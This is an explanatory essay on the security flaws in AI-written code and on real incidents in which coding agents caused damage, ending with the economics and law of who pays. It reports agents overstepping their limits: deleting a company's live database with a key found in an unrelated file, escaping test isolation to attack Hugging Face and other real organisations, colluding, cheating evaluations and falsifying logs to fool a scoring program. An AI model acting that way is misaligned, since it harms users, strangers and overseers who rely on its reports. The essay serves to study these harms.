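Suppose a clinic asks a coding agent to build a web page where patients can read letters from their doctor. Each letter's web address ends in its own number, such as 5012. Before showing a letter, the program should check that the visitor has logged in and that the letter belongs to that visitor. The agent includes the login check but leaves out the ownership check.

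1. The tests pass. One test logs in as a patient and opens that patient's letter, and another confirms that a visitor who has not logged in sees nothing. Nobody wrote a test in which one patient asks for another's letter.
2. The clinic releases the page, and it works.
3. The flaw sits unnoticed, perhaps for years, because patients click on links to their own letters and have no reason to edit the address.
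4. Someone changes 5012 to 5013 and sees a stranger's diagnosis. A short script can then request every number in turn and copy all the letters overnight. The clinic's computers treat these as ordinary requests, so nobody gets an error message.

Security specialists call this broken access control. It does harm only when someone looks for the flaw, whereas other flaws need only an unusual input, like the file without a blank line that made the book app lose a title. In both cases, the tests pass because whoever wrote them did not think of the situation that causes the harm.

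Access control is hard for agents because requests usually describe what a page should do, not whom it should keep out. It was one of the main problems found in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a 2026 study of programs that people built by describing them to an AI. Of the applications already online, 91.0% had at least one vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. However, a whole application has many places where a mistake can occur, so the 91.0% figure would be less alarming if most human-written applications also had at least one vulnerability.

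### Working code that fails security tests

Concern about insecure AI code predates agents. In 2021, researchers found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 pieces of code that GitHub's Copilot suggested in security-relevant situations. According to *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), another early study found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure.

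Newer benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) test both whether code works and whether it is secure. The model gets a description of a feature, then some hidden tests check that the feature works and others try to attack it. In *BaxBench* (2025), models wrote the server side of web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the programs right, and the researchers could exploit about half of each model's correct programs.

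Later benchmarks gave agents whole projects to work in. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, which has 186 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the agent has to rewrite a removed feature that a programmer had once written with a vulnerability, which was later fixed. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) similarly turned each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs its own tests on code that was once part of a security fix. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the company's results for newer models.

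| Test | Model | Code works | Works and passes security tests | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| The same, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 53% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
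| Endor Labs, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The rows from different tests are not comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished far more of the tasks in one test than in another. Newer models did better within Endor Labs' test, the *Agent Security League* (2026), where the top security score was 24% in the spring and Fable 5.1 reached 37.4% in September. In October 2025, the security company Veracode found flaws in about 45% of AI-written samples, with no improvement as models became more capable, according to the Gradient Institute. More capable models now seem to do better. But 44% of Opus 5's working code was already secure, so Fable 5.1's lead over it comes from finishing more tasks.

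These scores do not mean that most AI-written code is vulnerable. The researchers chose tasks where somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu, Ge and colleagues preferred the hardest of those. Most code involves no decision that could lead to such a mistake. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran an automatic scanner over thousands of public files that credited an AI tool and found no vulnerability in 87.9% of them. But a scanner detects only known bad patterns, so it can't detect that a program shows a letter to the wrong patient. Benchmarks can also miss flaws, because they test only for weaknesses their makers thought of.

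Agents were best at avoiding flaws that a programmer can spot in the code itself. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' tests, 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure on tasks that risked a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list, compared with 18.3% on access control tasks. When the program had to avoid revealing private information, only one attempt in 144 succeeded.

An agent can test its code thoroughly and still miss a security flaw. In one case, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files. It chose a standard file reader that creates any program object named in the file, which can let an attacker's file take control of the server. The agent wrote 27 tests, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and added six more tests. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Two other models used a safer version of the same reader.

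### What human programmers would score

Zhao and colleagues included a task in SusVibes only if the human version worked but failed the security tests, so the original programmers would score zero for security. Agents did better than that, but the comparison is unfair to the programmers because the tasks were selected from their failures. The other benchmarks that reuse past vulnerabilities have the same problem. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to programmers who had not seen them before, with the same instructions and a similar time limit.

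Agents' scores may also be inflated, because the fixes are public and a model may have learned them in training. Endor Labs excludes a task from the score if it thinks a model could have memorised the fix. But memorised code can also introduce vulnerabilities. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu, Ge and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original public code, including its vulnerability. Some flaws in AI-written code are therefore copied from code that humans wrote.

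Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working in. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real projects written in C and C++, two languages in which memory errors are common. Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

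The effect was much smaller when the existing code had nothing to do with the task. Sun and colleagues also had agents write a new web application in a folder beside unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling the agents to follow the existing style, an ordinary request in a shared project, strengthened both effects.

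So an agent may write safer code in a well-kept project than its benchmark scores suggest, but in a neglected project it may repeat the mistakes already there. A human newcomer would probably copy some of those mistakes too, but Sun and colleagues did not test people.

### Asking for secure code

The benchmark results in the table partly reflect what agents do when nobody mentions security. Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated their tests with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The code still worked about as often. In the 2025 SusVibes tests, however, hints about security had lowered the share of working solutions by 7 points.

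Reminding models about security helps because they don't apply everything they have learned about it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76% on finding and patching security bugs on Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026), about three times its score for writing secure code without a reminder. *When Talk Isn't Code* found that a model can state a program's security requirements and still leave them out of the code.

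But the reminder did little for flaws that depend on who is allowed to see which data. An agent can check every input for malicious content without checking whether one patient should be able to open another's letter. The clinic would do better to write down the rule for who can open a letter, or to add a test in which one patient requests another's. Endor Labs' agents already had a general instruction to follow good security practice, and more than half of the newest models' working code still failed on security.

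Perceived stakes could matter here. Adding a sentence to a request takes almost no effort, but a developer who thinks nothing can go wrong has no reason to do it.

### Bugs in real projects

Outside benchmarks, agents' record looks better. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all merged into popular Python projects. They searched for later bug fixes and traced the corrected lines back to the changes that introduced them. Agents' pull requests caused bugs less often than people's in all four periods they examined, but the difference was tiny, and it was statistically significant in only one period.

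*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million projects for signs of agents. Developers undid 1.1% of the changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human changes. For OpenHands, another agent, they undid 1.4%, compared with 1.0% of the human changes in that comparison, perhaps because people use OpenHands more in new and experimental projects. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file had been made with Claude Code a third as often as its share of all changes would predict.

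These studies could make agents look better than they are. People tend to give agents narrow, well-defined tasks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined only merged pull requests, so a maintainer had already rejected the worst ones. Khosravani and Mockus counted only bug fixes made by people, and agents may repair many of their own bugs. Most importantly, both methods find only bugs that somebody has noticed, so the missing check at the clinic would count as a success until somebody fixed it.

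However, automatic measures of code quality worsened in projects that adopted agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared public projects before and after they adopted agents with similar projects that had not adopted them. Where agents were the first AI tool, lines added each month rose by 77%. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely problems rose by 18%, and complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35%. In projects that had already used AI tools, complexity rose by 43% with no lasting gain in development speed.

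The 77% refers to new lines each month, while the 18% refers to warnings in the whole project, old code included, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the code improved. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for each project's size, so extra code alone probably doesn't explain the extra warnings. But a warning is not a failure, and some of the measures had begun to diverge before the projects adopted agents, which weakens the case that agents were the cause.

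### More code, more flaws

The number of new flaws is the number of new lines of code multiplied by the average number of flaws per line. Developers usually discuss flaws per line, but the people who depend on software are exposed to the total.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

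He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their former number, while those that undid earlier work rose to 1.4 times, so the share that undid earlier work fell by about a fifth. Bug fixes per developer rose faster, to 2.6 times, but the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They also had no data on outages or security breaches.

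If a company triples its code output, the rate of flaws has to fall by two thirds to keep the total number of flaws the same. None of the benchmarks shows an improvement that large from one generation of models to the next. In Endor Labs' tests, the insecure share of working code fell by less than a fifth, from 70% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% with GPT-6 Astra.

More flaws do not necessarily cause proportionally more harm. Much of the new code may be in hobby projects or internal tools that few people use, and some of it repairs older flaws. But the same increase in flaws in a payroll or hospital records system would affect many people who never chose the software.

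### Flaws in public databases

The best evidence of harm would be a count of real vulnerabilities by whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The public CVE catalogue lists thousands of vulnerabilities, but its entries describe the flaw and the affected product, not who wrote the faulty code.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a program to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. The study covered more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, and changes in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Some types of weakness were more common in the code that the program attributed to AI. Nearly identical insecure passages also turned up in unrelated projects, probably because their developers had used the same models. When people reviewed AI-written code only lightly, its defects lasted longer and spread to more files.

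These patterns fit the copying that Sun and colleagues found, but they don't establish that AI causes more vulnerabilities than people do. The program that identifies AI code can misclassify code, and the study found that people still wrote most security-critical code. The CVE catalogue also leaves out most of the software that researchers worry about. It mainly covers products that many organisations install, so a leak from one clinic's website would usually not appear there.

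### Did four in five organisations have outages?

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the technology site LeadDev in October, reports that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. The figure comes from a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. Of these, 81% linked AI coding tools to at least one outage or "production incident" at their organisation over the preceding six months.

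That is a weaker claim than LeadDev's summary. A production incident can be much milder than an outage, and "linked to" does not mean "caused by". The incident could also be linked to something an agent did, such as deleting data, rather than to code it wrote. The leaders worked at large companies with difficult software, so they don't represent organisations in general.

Large companies also have many incidents, and Undo's survey counted a company if AI tools played a part in just one. If a company has 20 incidents in six months and each has an independent 8% chance of involving AI tools, the chance that at least one does is 81%. Agents write nearly half of the code in JetBrains' survey, so AI-written code would be involved in far more than 8% of incidents even if it were as reliable as human code. Undo's survey can't show that AI made outages more common, because it didn't compare the number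 of incidents before and after companies adopted the tools.

More worryingly, the leaders in the survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before their engineers fully understand it. This is also only an impression, but it fits the decline in human review that He and colleagues measured.

### Using AI to find and repair flaws

The number of flaws in deployed software depends on how fast people introduce and repair them, and AI speeds up both. On Vals AI's leaderboard in early November 2026, the best model scored 80% on finding and patching security bugs. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 76% at an average cost of 13 cents per test.

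Agents can also find some of their own mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In Endor Labs' test, 89 of the 156 working patches that Fable 5.1 produced (57%) were insecure. If the agent had found and repaired 69.9% of those, only 27 of the 156 (17%) would have remained insecure.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Sun and colleagues tested memory errors, which agents handle better than missing permission checks. They also asked only about vulnerable code, so the 69.9% does not measure false alarms. Developers can learn to ignore a reviewer that often objects to sound code, just as they seem to learn to ignore constant permission requests. A second model may catch different mistakes. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six models succeeded on 44% of the tasks, while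 the best single model succeeded on 25.1%, but a developer would need to know which of the six answers to trust.

Human review costs far more than computing. Haynes estimates that half an hour of an engineer's time for each of the 156 working patches would cost about $7,800, while computing for the whole run cost $672. The engineer has to read every patch because the ordinary test results don't distinguish the 67 secure ones from the rest. If writing code keeps getting cheaper, this imbalance will grow, and so will the temptation to skip the review.

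Cheap AI review makes it less dangerous to skip human review, but only if somebody runs the AI review. A large company can scan its code every night. A clinic that paid for one web page and has no programmer on staff may never scan that page, while an attacker can use similar tools to search thousands of such sites for a missing security check.

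## What damage have coding agents done by their own actions?

Agents can cause harm while they work, even if the code they write is sound. In 2026 agents deleted their users' files, wiped a company's live database and broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Nobody reported an injury in any of these cases. The losses were data, working time and privacy, and they fell on the user who chose the agent, on that user's customers or on strangers.

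### The user's own files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, an incident TechRadar covered in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment for the project, which analysed historical data on stock options. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated links to folders elsewhere on the computer as ordinary folders and deleted the working files they led to.

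The agent also wrecked the project's version history, which programmers normally use to undo mistakes. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy on another computer. If the story is accurate, the loss was permanent, but the story rests on one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. SC Media UK took its account from TechRadar and left out the "allegedly" in TechRadar's headline.

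Users of other agents have described similar losses, also without outside confirmation. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Codex wiped about 240 gigabytes of downloads, game files and source code after a request to move a project to another drive. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum, reports that the Antigravity agent erased decades of personal files, including family photographs that had no copy online and can't be retaken.

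In all three accounts, the person who lost the files had chosen the agent and given it access to those files. The claim that people bear the harm from their own software errors is therefore close to true here, and these users had a reason to keep backups. But they probably had little idea how likely such a loss was.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that small car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

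1. The agent was doing a routine task in a copy of the system that PocketOS keeps for testing, and some login details did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It used an access key that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but Railway's keys gave access to everything.
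4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data and also its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

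Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and many articles repeated this. But Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and by then the rental firms were already working from the old backup.

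PocketOS got its deleted data back only because Railway could recover data that PocketOS itself could not reach. The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. Those firms had chosen PocketOS's software but not the agent that worked on it, and the drivers waiting at the counter had no say in either choice.

Crane blames Cursor, whose safety rules did not stop the agent, and Railway, whose system let one command destroy everything. Railway now delays deletions requested by a program for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. PocketOS also left the key where the agent could find it, although Crane says the company would never have stored it there if it had known what the key could do. He doesn't say whether anyone was approving the agent's commands.

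When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession. The answer suggests that the agent had received the rules, but it is poor evidence of why they failed, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one.

### A television season that AI probably did not delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*, a month before its premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

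TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved (Priestley (2026), *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (2026) also reported the denial. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors are re-editing the season, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

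TV4's account, that its own side deleted the material, is embarrassing too, even if TV4 might prefer not to embarrass its production company. TV4 is also a better source than the anonymous ones because it is named and has investigated. Unless more evidence appears, this case does not belong on a list of harms caused by agents.

The TV4 case shows how lists of agent incidents can go wrong. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, blamed an agent, even though the article included TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor". A website about computer hardware would probably not have covered a Swedish reality show's failed backup without the AI angle. People also delete months of work, but their mistakes attract less attention.

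### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and it ran the test without the filters that limit its public products. It had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents found a way out.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks were impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct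 answers without solving the tasks.

The agents then assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the program worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI's first account (2026) instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

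Hugging Face bore most of the damage. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of its passwords and keys. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the keys, brought in forensic specialists and informed the police. It also advised users to replace their own access keys, which meant some work even for people whose data was never touched.

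Hugging Face later concluded that the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently related to the test, plus some technical records of searches (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details exposed online. The agents used two of the accounts to help with the attack and only read data in the other two.

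Hugging Face detected the attack, but OpenAI, the company responsible, did not realise for about a week that its agents were involved. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later it found evidence of its agents' involvement, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

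These facts about who was harmed come from the two companies. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not the extent of the security compromise, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a separate summary of the investigation. He also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of it came from an internal prototype, so the case is weak evidence of how often the agents developers use every day would act similarly.

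### Claude in other companies' systems

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

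- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran it in about an hour, before the library's security system removed it. Claude then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
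- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

These errors were not noticed quickly. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected nothing, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic did not find another incident, from January, until August.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure, because Claude, in its written reasoning, had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real and had recklessly pursued its task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping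 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and the agent's confession at PocketOS calls for the same caution.

The description of the damage changed too. The July account of the Opus 4.7 case mentions access to several hundred rows of a live database but does not mention deleted records. Like Optus's early counts of failed emergency calls, the first report understated the harm.

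In all these tests, Claude had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic ran them without its usual safeguards, so it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also tested Claude Code's automatic reviewer on the three main incidents and found that it would have blocked two. But the PocketOS agent was doing ordinary work when it, too, pursued its task using access that nobody had meant it to have.

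In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Who lost, and what they got back

| Case | Who bore the loss | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 48,218 files (developer's account) | The user | No, the project's history was lost too |
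| Antigravity (user's account) | The user | No, the personal files had no online copy |
| PocketOS | The user, its customers and their customers | The data, within days; the lost working time, no |
| *The Challenge* (probably no agent) | The broadcaster and production company | Partly, by editing the raw footage again |
| Hugging Face | A stranger, and the owners of accounts on four other services | Machines and keys, yes; copied data, no |
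| Claude's security tests | Strangers | Copied data, no |

Whether people can undo an agent's action depends largely on whether it deleted data or copied it. They can reverse a deletion if another copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach, but they can't make a stranger's data secret again. The agent at PocketOS destroyed the backups along with the database, and the Reddit developer lost the project's history along with the files. Deletions aren't automatically reversible, but a careful user can make most of them so by storing backups elsewhere, which is cheap.

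The losses in the table from ordinary use fell mainly on the user, except at PocketOS. The strangers were harmed by AI companies' experiments, in which agents were told to attack. Taken at face value, this supports part of the low-stakes belief, since developers who use agents for everyday work seem to hurt mostly themselves.

Harms to strangers are probably underrepresented among the known cases, however. Users notice when their own files disappear, and they know which agent was running. Strangers may not notice an intrusion at all, as with the organisations that Claude entered, or may have no way to trace it. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but it learned whose agent it was only because OpenAI came forward. A small business in the same position might never learn whose agent was responsible.

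### What incident reports cannot show

Developers who lose their own files to an agent don't have to tell anyone. Crane's story became public because he chose to post it, and many people in his position would rather keep quiet. Few people post about sessions in which an agent deleted nothing, either, so a collection of incidents can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen.

*Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, counts three reports on Claude Code's public issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026. If users ran ten million sessions in those two weeks, which is a guess, and everyone who lost work filed a report, the rate was one loss in about 3.3 million sessions. If only one victim in a hundred filed a report, it was one in about 33,000. We don't know what share of victims filed reports.

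Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the number of runs it searched, but the rate of harm depends heavily on which runs are counted. The July search found six harmful runs among 141,006 security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The wider September search found seven among roughly 481 million records of many kinds, or about one in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mostly because the search included a huge number of records in which Claude had no opportunity to harm an outsider. Neither rate measures the risk when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug.

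Public databases help people find cases, but they also contain the faults of the reports they collect. For example, the AI Incident Database includes an article on PocketOS in which a journalist reported that the deletion wiped out months of data. That was a fair summary at the time, but it was out of date within days.

Even an agent's log may not be reliable. The agents in OpenAI's test expected the scoring program to read their logs, and some worked out how to make a log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the logs they examined. All of these entries were small trials, but an investigator who relies on the log alone could miss a more serious falsification.

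Whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace also depends on how much damage people do. TV4's staff apparently lost a season of television without using AI. A fair comparison would count the losses caused by people and by agents with the same access doing the same work. It would also have to include the extra work that agents make possible, which can raise both total losses and the total number of flaws in code even if each task goes wrong less often.

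METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It is urging the companies to record incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. Such records would show much more about what happens inside those companies, where agents run with the fewest safeguards, but they would not cover a firm like PocketOS, which used one company's model through another's tool and stored its data with a third.

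## Who pays for the damage, and what is left out of the price?

The cost of a software failure often falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, for example, car-rental firms and their customers bore part of the cost. Lawsuits, contracts, insurance, lost customers and fines can push some of that cost back onto the company responsible. This works fairly well between large businesses but badly for strangers who lose only money or time.

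### A review that does not pay for itself

Suppose a coding agent saves a firm $50,000 on a project, but the software has a 1% chance of later failing in a way that costs the firm $200,000 and other people $4 million. Paying an engineer $5,000 to review the agent's work would halve the chance of failure. An expected loss is the size of a loss times its probability, so without the review, the firm's expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000.

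| | The firm alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the agent | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss without a review | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| **Net benefit without a review** | **$48,000** | **$8,000** |
| Expected loss with a review | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| Cost of the review | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Net benefit with a review** | **$44,000** | **$24,000** |

The review costs $5,000 and would reduce expected losses by $21,000 in total, but only $1,000 of that saving would go to the firm, so the firm skips it. It could make this choice without being reckless or getting any of the numbers wrong. The agent is worth using with or without the review, so banning agents would only lose the benefit of using them.

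The firm would buy the review if it expected to pay at least a fifth of other people's losses. Halving a 1% chance of failure is worth the review's $5,000 price once a failure would cost the firm $1 million, which is its own $200,000 loss plus $800,000 of other people's $4 million. A $15,000 review with the same effect would still be worth having for everyone together, but the firm would buy it only if it expected to pay at least 70% of other people's losses.

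Making the firm pay also does little if it underestimates the danger. Even a firm that expected to pay the full $4.2 million would skip the $5,000 review if it thought the chance of failure was below about 1 in 420. A firm can therefore take too little care because it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, because it underestimates the danger, or for both reasons.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that systems often fail because the people who protect them do not bear the full cost of failure. In cases of cash machine fraud, for example, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. The Post Office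 similarly made its postmasters repay the false shortfalls that Horizon produced.

The firm's own loss in the worked example is realistic. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, Sasha Romanosky (2016) used records of more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the firm less than $200,000, which was about what it spent on IT security in a year and 0.4% of its revenue. Averages are much higher, partly because a few incidents are enormous. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 put the average at $4.44 million. Both figures leave out the harm to the people whose data leaked.

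### What a court will award

Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to them and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Many software cases fail because the loss is purely economic, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damaged property. Courts in Britain and most American states generally award nothing in negligence for such loss.

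The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is a standard illustration. Workmen digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory won compensation for the metal in its furnace, which the power cut had damaged, and for the profit it would have made on that metal. It got nothing for four more batches it could have melted if the power had stayed on.

Most losses from software failures resemble those four batches, because they involve no property damage or injury. The underpaid worker from the first section has lost only money, so a negligence claim against the payroll company would probably fail, though the employer still owes the wages. The rule does not block a claim by the family of someone who died after an emergency call failed, but they would have to prove that an ambulance would have saved the person, which may be impossible.

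There are good reasons for the rule. One faulty update can cause small losses to millions of people, so without the rule a company could face a bill far out of proportion to its mistake. One business's loss is also often another's gain. During ransomware attacks, neighbouring hospitals took in patients from the attacked hospitals, so a software company that had to repay an attacked hospital in full would pay for more than society lost. But nobody gains from the hours a stranded traveller loses, and the rule excludes those too.

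### The CrowdStrike outage in court

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost airlines hundreds of millions of dollars and stranded well over a million passengers. Some of the passengers sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). The court held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which overrides state-law claims about airline services, applied even though the passengers were suing a software company.

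That left passengers to seek compensation from the airlines. One passenger, Vittorio Muzzi, spent €5,000 after Delta Air Lines cancelled his flight from Amsterdam to Florida, and Delta offered him €588, according to Insurance Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Computer Outage* (2025). A judge has let the passengers' case against Delta go ahead.

Delta, in turn, sued CrowdStrike. It says it cancelled 7,000 flights and lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, while saving $50 million on fuel. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). In many places a contract can limit what a company owes for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence. Delta alleges that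 CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Gizmodo quotes the judge on this point, but she was describing Delta's allegation, which Delta still has to prove.

The judge also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass. She dismissed its claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, which leans towards CrowdStrike.

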